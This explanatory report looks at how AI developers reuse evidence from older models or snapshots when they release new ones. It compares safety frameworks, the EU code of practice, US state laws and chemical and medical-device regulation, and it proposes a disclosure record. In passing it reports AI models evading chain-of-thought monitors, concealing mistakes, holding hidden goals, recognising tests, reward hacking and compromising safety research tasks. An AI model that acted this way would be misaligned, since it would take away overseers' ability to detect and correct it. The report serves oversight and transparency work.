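Automation should make retesting faster. If software could find the circuits in each new model, researchers would rarely need to generalise from one model to another. Trott considers this possibility and argues that a theory of when findings generalise would still help researchers describe how models are alike. But for a release decision, a quick and reliable test of the new model would nearly always be better than an argument based on findings from an older one.

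Some experiments take too long to repeat, such as retraining a large model to see whether a training error affected it. OpenAI ran this experiment for GPT-5.4 Instant but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A developer who can't repeat an experiment can still use the evidence from the other model, but should make a weaker claim, for example that the error probably had little effect.

Outside researchers may object that they have little choice of model, because small open models are often the only ones whose internals they can study. Trott accepts that this is a serious problem. The available models are not a representative sample, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes. Few also come with the alternative seeds and snapshots that a careful comparison needs, so he suggests using model families that include them, such as Pythia and OLMo 2.

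Research on small models can produce methods, show that a mechanism is possible and reveal dangers, all of which transfer relatively well. It is weaker evidence about rates in a much larger model, especially since Venkatesh found that a circuit can change abruptly with size. Outside researchers may be unable to run a bridging test on the larger model, but a developer that cites a small-model study doesn't have that excuse, because it has its new model's weights and activations and can usually run the test.

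## What do existing rules say about reusing evidence from an earlier model or product?

Most existing rules base the amount of testing a new AI model needs on whether it is more capable or more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed. They contain little about reusing interpretability or monitoring research, although those results can change even when a model's capabilities barely do. Regulators of chemicals and medical devices have dealt with similar questions for decades, and their experience shows how a company can justify relying on evidence from an earlier product and how that can go wrong.

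### Anthropic's test for a "notably more capable" model

AI companies wrote the first of these rules for themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, in 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing severe risks from its models, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about three months after Opus 4. As Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains, the policy required comprehensive testing only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. A model could meet this standard in two ways:

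- It was notably more capable on automated tests in risky domains, by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms).
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods for drawing out a model's capabilities had accumulated.

The comparison was with the last fully tested model, which was not necessarily the last release. If each update added 20% to effective compute, the eighth would have about 4.3 times the effective compute of the tested model (1.2⁸), and Anthropic would have to test it fully. If Anthropic compared each update only with the previous one, the increase would always be 20% and would never reach the threshold.

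Opus 4.1 met neither criterion, so the policy required no new tests, but Anthropic ran some anyway. It expected the model to behave much like Opus 4 because of how the company had built it, and looked mainly for large, unexpected changes. An automated auditor held 1,160 simulated conversations with each of three models, including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 cooperated with egregious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. It also seemed slightly more likely to suspect it was being tested, and did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking.

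A rule based on capability would have missed all of these changes. They were small, but they show that a model's behaviour can shift without a large gain in capability. Anthropic's voluntary tests were therefore better evidence that Opus 4.1 resembled Opus 4 than the fact that the newer model fell below the threshold.

In the addendum, Anthropic also reports results from a simulated blackmail scenario that it ran on earlier snapshots from training. Directly below the results, it discloses that these snapshots were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released models.

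### What replaced the test

Anthropic (2026) describes the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a comprehensive rewrite. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones.

Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. This clause has no numerical threshold like the old fourfold one. An analysis in a system card counts, so each release can become the point of comparison for the next. That analysis may depend on an earlier one, as when Anthropic used its risk assessment of Fable 5 as the starting point for its assessment of Opus 5.

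The regular risk reports limit this problem because Anthropic has to provide capability and alignment evaluations for each model the reports cover. It can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The policy also includes a plan to use interpretability in alignment assessments once models can automate AI research, but does not specify which snapshot researchers should study.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

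To keep up with more frequent releases, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses quick automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests are still valid. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

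A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026), covers the company's legal obligations in California and the EU. It allows "lighter-touch" tests when OpenAI releases an updated model. These tests can lead to further safeguards or a new report to EU regulators.

The EU code lets a company skip a six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, propensities (behavioral tendencies) and affordances (such as access to tools) have not changed. OpenAI's version of this exception, which is meant to follow the code, mentions only material changes to capabilities. It could therefore apply when the code's exception does not, for example if an update made a model's reasoning harder to monitor without changing its capabilities. OpenAI would still have to update the report if it had reason to believe that the change materially undermined its case for accepting the risks.

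Under the same framework, a model reaches the second of three tiers for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by chain-of-thought monitors. This gives OpenAI a reason to measure monitorability again for each new model, although it calls most of these tiers exploratory.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still writing the rules, but the documentation would have to cover a particular training run, which would make it harder to rely only on evidence from an older model.

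The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also bases retesting mainly on capability. The company generally assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU has the most detailed rules on relying on an earlier model. They are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter's lead authors put the number at about 5 to 15 in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

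A developer first needs a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

1. The model was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. Otherwise, it must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for a developer's own models.
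3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The developer can then treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can ignore minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.
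3. There are no known differences between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The comparison applies to one risk at a time. For example, a new model could be similarly safe with respect to biological weapons but not loss of control.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the most capable of the three, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little extra to do for those two. Like Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 and Fable 5, this reasoning works better for dangers that grow with capability than for alignment.

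"Similarly safe" status removes several outside checks. The developer does not have to commission independent evaluations before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards, including access to the model's chains of thought. If the status applies to every identified risk, the six-monthly reports are optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, such a model is also exempt from publishing summaries. The developer still has to explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions, but the public may never see the explanation.

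### Do the EU conditions cover internals and monitoring?

The conditions cover safeguards but do not mention probes, internal features or monitorability by name. If a company's case for safety depends on a probe that it knows works less well on the new model, the third condition may not be met.

The weak point is the word "known". Suppose a company distils a large model into a cheaper one that scores lower on every benchmark but writes down less of its reasoning. If nobody has measured how well a monitor works on the cheaper model, the company knows of no difference. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by requiring a wide safety margin where information is missing, but do not say how wide.

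Other parts of the chapter are stricter. The more a developer's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly its own evaluations must test it. This applies even to models that qualify as similarly safe. A developer that relies heavily on a monitor would therefore have trouble justifying an old detection rate as its only evidence. Evaluators should also have access to activations and chains of thought where appropriate, which would let them rerun a probe or steering experiment.

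The chapter also gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of a change that the AI Office may need to know about. GPT-6 Astra's drop in monitorability would have been relevant under this provision even without a gain in capability.

When developers identify risks, they must consider serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, and such an incident can require a new report. Evidence from another model can therefore prompt an investigation without proof that the two models are alike, but a developer that wants to use it to reduce testing must justify doing so.

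### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting operations used for later fine-tuning. A developer that releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card.

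Every developer's report includes basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law does not require them to state which model snapshot each result came from or to run a bridging test.

It also largely leaves companies to define "substantially modified." Large developers have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a change is big enough to require a report. A company could reasonably base that decision on capability and overlook a change in monitorability.

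The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more here. A company could break this rule by presenting an old model's detection rate as a measurement of the new one, though the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. Clearly citing the older model would make such a breach much less likely.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it requires a similar report for new and substantially modified models. Neither state has anything as detailed as the EU's conditions for relying on a reference model.

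### Read-across in toxicology

Toxicologists often have to judge a chemical that nobody has fully tested. They can predict its hazards from tests on a similar chemical, a method called read-across. They call the tested chemical the source substance and the other the target substance.

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, a company can use read-across, which predicts a substance's hazards from data on a similar substance, instead of a new test if it documents why the prediction should hold. The argument starts from the substances' similar structure, but the company also has to explain why their remaining differences do not matter for the hazard in question. The European Chemicals Agency's *Read-Across Assessment Framework* (2017) sets out how the agency's experts check such explanations. For example, they may check whether the body breaks both substances down into the same products.

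A toxicologist who compared only the structures of two chemicals could make a deadly mistake. For example, ethylene glycol and propylene glycol differ by one small group of atoms, and both are used as antifreeze. The body turns ethylene glycol into oxalic acid, which can form crystals that damage the kidneys. It turns propylene glycol mostly into lactic acid, which it can normally process, and food manufacturers use propylene glycol as an additive.

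Companies make the argument separately for each hazard, because good evidence that two substances irritate skin equally does not show that they are equally likely to cause cancer. They often put the data in a table, with substances in columns and hazards in rows, so that gaps are easy to see. They may also run a short "bridging study" on both substances to check that the target substance follows the predicted pattern.

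An AI developer could use the same format, with models in the columns and claims in the rows. For a deception probe, the developer would have to explain why later training should not have changed the probe's detection rate, and test the probe on a sample of the new model's answers. Showing that one model was derived from the other would not be enough on its own, just as showing that two chemicals share a structure is not enough.

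### Substantial equivalence and the problem of chains

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate-risk medical devices through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the company must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

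The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. Some chains of comparison go back to devices sold before May 1976, when the current system began. The FDA had never systematically assessed many of those devices. In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, concluded that equivalence to such devices could not by itself establish that a new device was safe and effective. It recommended replacing the 510(k) route, though it did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis.

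The best-known example is DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip implant that reached the US market through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's chain of predicates through nearly a hundred devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years.

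A chain of comparisons can hide a large decline even when each comparison is reasonable. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of one model's misbehaviour, and the developer accepts a drop of one percentage point as negligible. If the rate falls by one point with each release, ten releases in a row will pass, but the monitor will then catch only 85% and miss three times the share of misbehaviour it missed at the start.

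| Release | Detection rate | Change from previous release | Change from first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 95% | — | — |
| 1st successor | 94% | −1 point | −1 point |
| 5th successor | 90% | −1 point | −5 points |
| 10th successor | 85% | −1 point | −10 points |

The developer might not notice the individual drops, because with 500 labelled examples per model, chance alone could easily produce a two-point difference. Also comparing each model with the first would reveal the trend much sooner.

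AI companies often compare a model mainly with its predecessor. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. Such comparisons are a good way to find out what has changed since the last release. Comparing three successive models, as in the Astra card's controllability test, can also reveal a longer trend.

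The EU code limits chains better than the 510(k) route does. A reference model must normally have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped parts of it as "similarly safe" arguably has not. But the code does not explicitly rule out using such a model as the next reference. It also requires that benchmark scores do not rise, which limits how far capability can drift along a chain, but not how far monitorability can.

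Like the 510(k) route, the code accepts older products that may never have had a full assessment. This matters less for AI, because most new frontier models will score higher than models from before July 2025.

The code is also stricter than US device law when a reference turns out to be unsafe. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Under US device law, a voluntary recall does not by itself disqualify a predicate or the devices that relied on it. In 2023, the FDA issued draft guidance advising companies to avoid predicates with design-related recalls.

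### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Chemists know much about how a molecule's structure affects its behaviour, so toxicologists can often explain why a small structural difference should matter. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how changing a model's weights affects its behaviour, so an argument from similarity is usually weaker for language models than for well-studied chemicals.

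Unlike a chemical, a language model can recognise that it is being tested, and a new model may do so more often than its predecessor did. The two models can then get the same score for different reasons. Developers also train models on the kinds of behaviour they later test, which can improve test scores more than it improves behaviour elsewhere.

AI developers also have less reason to avoid new tests. Read-across between chemicals spares laboratory animals, and a hip implant may take years to fail, so testing a new one is slow. A developer can often rerun a probe or monitoring test on a new model in days without harming anyone, although rare dangers take longer to study.

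The rules also differ in who decides whether the earlier evidence is enough. The FDA has to clear a 510(k) device before the company can sell it, and the European Chemicals Agency can reject a read-across argument and require the missing test. Under the EU code, an AI developer judges for itself whether a new model is similarly safe, and usually has to give the AI Office its reasons by the time it releases the model. California doesn't require prior approval either. People may therefore start using a model before anyone outside the company has checked whether the comparison is right.

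## What should a developer disclose when its evidence comes from another model?

A developer that relies on evidence from another model should disclose which model and snapshot the researchers studied, what it is applying from that research to the new model, how the two models differ, and whether it has checked the result on the new model. Existing reporting proposals include some of these disclosures, but mostly for tests of dangerous capabilities. They include far fewer for evidence about a model's internals or how well a monitor can follow its reasoning.

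### What existing proposals ask about the version tested

The system card grew out of the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. The model card was a short document that accompanied a trained model and covered its intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations (Samadi, 2026, *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*). That format suits one finished model with one set of tests, but system cards often include evidence from several snapshots.

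The clearest disclosure rule about model versions applies to tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and set out what developers should report about such tests. For minimum credit, a developer must state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and which safeguards were active. For full credit, a developer that tested only other versions must also estimate how much their capabilities differ from the released model's. There is no established method for making this estimate, so McCaslin and colleagues accept a comparison on a shared benchmark or even a short description of the differences.

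A probe's error rates can change even when a model's capabilities don't, so an estimate of capability isn't enough to support a claim about a probe. McCaslin and colleagues think their standard would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. To cover internals and monitoring, it would need to have developers compare the two models on whatever the claim is about, such as a detection rate or the effect of steering.

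*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. One question is whether a company names the models from which its own model derives. Others cover the stages of training, the company's version policy and its change log. Disclosing all of this would help readers trace a model's ancestry. But the short definitions of the 30 questions about the model itself don't mention probes, the monitoring of reasoning, or which snapshot produced a test result.

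A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Samadi compared eight release documents from four companies and argues that system cards work as safety cases in practice, although developers rarely call them that. In the stronger documents, an outsider can follow the argument from the tested model to the deployed system. In the o1 system card, for example, OpenAI warns that the released version might perform differently from the near-final one the company tested.

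In a full safety case, a developer would have to explain why it applies evidence from one model to another, but it would still have to work out which similarities between the models matter for a probe or a monitor.

Some researchers want stricter reporting in interpretability research. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends version control for published checkpoints and a structured format for thresholds, datasets and code so that an auditor can recompute the results. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. These practices would make the original study easier to check, but a developer would still have to explain why the study's result applies to a new model.

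The most detailed proposal on monitoring comes from Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. It builds on the request in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers publish monitorability results, methods and limitations in system cards. Davies and Bearman ask for five disclosures:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture
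- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithfully it reflects the model's computation
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning

They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave all three full marks for the last item and partial marks for the other four.

Davies and Bearman want developers to report these results every quarter or with every release, which would reduce the need to rely on old scores. They also ask developers to identify material differences between the tested monitoring setup and the one used in production. None of their five items covers probes, internal features, or how to label scores that come from another model.

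Even a disclosed fact can be easy to miss. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula concluded that Anthropic had reported some declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. One was UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about test data that had leaked into training and about how its models compare with competitors'.

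### A short record for each claim

The eight-field record below is this reference's proposal, not an existing standard. A developer would complete one for each claim about a model's internals or monitoring that affects the safety conclusion and relies on evidence from another model or an earlier snapshot of the same model.

| Field | What the developer writes | A failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
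| Source | The model and snapshot that researchers studied | Readers mistake an early result for a final one. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering than the released model. |
| Target | The model, snapshot and safeguards that the claim covers | A result for one model appears to cover a whole product. Fable 5.1 sometimes hands a conversation to an older model. |
| What the developer transferred | A method, trained tool, finding or score | A detection rate from an old model looks like a measurement of the new one. |
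| Known differences | Later training, and changes in size or architecture | The tool no longer fits. A base model's SAE failed on the chat version of Gemma, whose weights had changed unusually far. |
| Bridging test | What the test measured, its size and its result, or "none" | The test checked the wrong thing. An SAE can fit a chat model well even when the features most specific to harmful requests have changed. |
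| Performance on the target | Error rates and the threshold, or the steering strength | False alarms rise sharply at an old threshold while AUROC barely changes. |
| Weight in the release decision | What the developer would have decided without this evidence | Evidence that began as background becomes the main support for a later release. |
| Retest event | The change or incident that would reopen the claim | A finding expires. OpenAI's result that models had little control over their reasoning stopped holding within six months. |

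A developer that hasn't run a bridging test on the new model can enter "None" for that item. Readers can then distinguish it from a developer that ran the test and found no change.

A bridging test can sometimes take little effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that makes a language model grade whether a person can follow a piece of reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. A developer could run the same prompt on an old model's reasoning and a new one's to see whether ordinary reasoning had changed. Emmons and colleagues warn, however, that this grading can't replace tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

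The entry on weight should explain how the evidence affected a decision, because words such as "supporting" or "additional" are too vague to check. A developer might write, "Without this result, we would still have released the model, but only to existing business customers." If the developer can't say what would have changed without the result, the evidence probably had little influence and should be less prominent in the card.

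An event that triggers a retest should be specific enough for someone else to notice when it happens. New weights, a replacement monitor or access to new tools would all qualify, as would an incident like those that led Anthropic to raise its assessment of alignment risk. In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask developers to state what would falsify their conclusions about a model's capabilities.

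### Wording that matches the evidence

A disclosure in an appendix won't help someone who reads only the summary. Wherever the developer makes a safety claim, including in launch posts, the claim itself should therefore match the evidence.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Target-matched | "We found in this model that …" |
| Earlier-snapshot | "In a snapshot from before the end of post-training, we found that …, and we have not repeated the test on the released version." |
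| Cross-model | "In Model A, we found that …, and we expect Model B to be similar because …" |

The name of the model studied belongs in the same sentence as the finding, because people quote single sentences and a caveat two paragraphs later gets lost. Phrases such as "our models" and "our research shows" also leave the source unclear, since they could refer to any model the company has studied. The present tense can also mislead. "Our probe detects" suggests that the probe works now, on the product, while "our probe detected" prompts the reader to ask which model it was tested on.

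Anthropic comes close to this standard in its launch post for Fable 5, where it names Mythos 5 as the model it assessed. But it writes that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar". Writing that it expected the alignment to be similar would have made it clearer that this was an inference.

### The record for Anthropic's steering experiment

The experiment that suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview is a useful test of the record, because Anthropic described the method in detail but ran the experiment on an early version of the model. In the table, "no information" means only that the information is missing from the card's section on that experiment.

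| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | "A previous version" of Mythos Preview. No information on which snapshot, or when Anthropic saved it. |
| Target | The final Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of partners. |
| What Anthropic transferred | A finding: suppressing signs of evaluation awareness moderately increases misaligned behaviour. The method came from earlier cards, and Anthropic ran it again. |
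| Known differences | No information on what training came after the snapshot. |
| Bridging test | No information on any repeat with the final version. |
| Performance on the target | No information for the final version. On the early version, Anthropic steered at a tenth of the average size of the activations in the middle layer. |
| Weight in the release decision | No information. |
| Retest event | No information. |

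Anthropic disclosed the mismatch in the text and under the charts. It also explained that it chose roughly the strongest steering that kept garbled or otherwise unusual output at negligible levels. Another researcher would need to know this to repeat the work.

The gaps prevent a reader from judging which way the error might go. Anthropic made the first early version available to its staff on February 24 and published the card on April 7. The model could have changed a good deal in those six weeks if Anthropic steered a February version, though the change may have been trivial if it steered one from late March. A snapshot date and one line about later training would reduce this uncertainty.

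It would have helped more to run a small sample of the same scenarios on both the early and final versions, with and without steering, at the same strength. The runs without steering would show whether the final version behaved differently, and the runs with steering would show whether suppressing evaluation awareness still had a moderate effect. If Anthropic did not do this, an accurate disclosure would be, "In an early version of Mythos Preview, suppressing signs of evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, and we have not repeated the experiment on the final version."

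### Rewriting a claim that is too broad

Suppose a company releases Model B with this invented claim in its system card:

"Our interpretability research confirms that our models do not pursue hidden goals, and our monitoring reliably catches attempts to conceal mistakes."

The research behind it has two parts. The company searched Model A, the predecessor of Model B, for hidden goals. Its method had found 9 of 10 goals that researchers planted in test copies of Model A, and it found nothing in Model A itself. The company also tested its monitor on both models. On Model A, the monitor flagged 276 of 300 transcripts in which the model had concealed a mistake, or 92%. On Model B, it flagged 81 of 100. An accurate version would be:

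"We found no hidden goals in Model A, the predecessor of Model B, using a method that had detected 9 of 10 goals we planted. We have not run this search on Model B, which had more reinforcement learning on long coding tasks. Our monitor flagged 81% of 100 Model B transcripts with a concealed mistake, compared with 92% for Model A, at a threshold that flags 1% of honest transcripts from each model."

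The original sentence joined a negative finding about one model to a detection rate for another, and it hid a decline in detection. With 100 transcripts, the true detection rate on Model B could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 87%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 92%. A customer who knew about the drop might review more of Model B's work by hand.

The accurate version is more than three times as long, which would be a problem in a launch post. A developer can still be honest in a short version, such as "Our monitor caught about four in five concealed mistakes in tests of this model. We have searched for hidden goals only in its predecessor."

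### Trade secrets

Developers would have the most reason to object to disclosing known differences between the models. Davies and Bearman note that companies are much less likely to disclose what makes a model harder to monitor than how monitorable it is, because the causes involve commercially sensitive training details.

The public entry can be coarse, however. It could read "more reinforcement learning after this snapshot" or "a change in architecture that lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down". Either would explain why a result might no longer hold, without helping a competitor much. A snapshot needs only an arbitrary label and a date.

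If even this is too sensitive, the developer can leave the information out of the public report, give it to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this method for hazardous details. It would also suit a list of the attacks that a probe misses, since such a list could help an attacker.

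Developers should always disclose publicly what type of model their evidence came from. Describing it as "a smaller research model" reveals almost nothing to competitors, but customers can then see that the evidence did not come from the product.

### Workload and box-ticking

Companies often prepare system cards under severe time pressure, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, but few claims would need a record. Of the 14 passages from Anthropic's documents compared earlier, eight carried some or much weight in a safety conclusion. Two of those were in the roughly 245-page Mythos Preview card.

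Developers could also store the records in a machine-readable format. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting system for benchmarks, held 101,955 results for 5,816 models in June 2026, with many of the results imported automatically. Structured records would make it easier to spot when a company had cited the same finding for five releases without retesting it.

Testing this record on a few published model cards would show which fields are hard to complete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard from McCaslin and colleagues to three existing model reports, partly to learn which recommendations might be hard to follow.

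Box-ticking is a more serious problem. The record lets the developer choose the test, so a developer could pick an easy one and write "passed". Davies and Bearman also avoid prescribing particular tests, so that developers have no single benchmark to optimise for.

Requiring developers to disclose the size of a test makes it harder to hide that the test was too small. Suppose a monitor's detection rate has fallen from 95% to 85%, and the developer tries it on only 20 examples. The monitor has about an 18% chance of missing at most one, the number expected at the old rate. Reporting "19 of 20" instead of "passed" lets readers see that the test was too small to rule out such a drop.

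### When candour costs more than silence

A developer that reports a weakness may be worse off than one that never looked for it. After OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, a US senator publicly pressed its chief executive about the model. Davies and Bearman see such scrutiny as an incentive to keep models monitorable, though they note that OpenAI released Astra anyway. The same scrutiny gives other developers a reason not to measure monitorability.

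Wan and colleagues found that five of the largest developers all scored near the middle of their transparency index. They suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but currently have little incentive to aim for a high one. Companies can also stop making voluntary disclosures. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Developers could borrow from the checklist that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires with every paper. The checklist, which *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reprints, has questions on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. Researchers answer yes, no or not applicable, and should add a sentence or two of explanation. The organisers reject any paper without the checklist, but an honest "no" is generally not a reason for rejection.

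Regulators, customers and researchers who rate companies could likewise accept "none" in the record and object to an empty field. The index from Wan and colleagues already works somewhat like this, because companies score points for disclosing even unflattering information.

Nobody should criticise a developer for admitting that it has not tested a probe on the new model, but the developer shouldn't count that probe as a working safeguard.

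### Who could check the record?

Any reader could check whether a record is complete, whether the launch post matches it and whether a retest event has happened since. The results themselves are harder to check. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card because those results depended on internal test systems, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public.

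Confidential access could fill part of this gap. According to Davies and Bearman, developers in a pilot risk assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shared internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may give evaluators raw reasoning when a particular assessment justifies it. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share architectural details that are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned of a high risk of accidental leaks.

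Different fields need different kinds of access. An evaluator with the model's reasoning could rerun a monitor, and one with its activations could rerun a probe. Checking the known differences would require training records, and checking the weight the evidence had in the release decision would require the company's internal discussions from before the release. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating their audit with evaluators who work inside the companies or with an independent verification organisation. Such evaluators would be best placed to check the last two fields.

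The developer should name whoever checked each field of its disclosure. An evaluator who has seen only a model's reasoning can confirm how often a monitor catches misbehaviour, but not whether the developer has listed every important difference between the two models.
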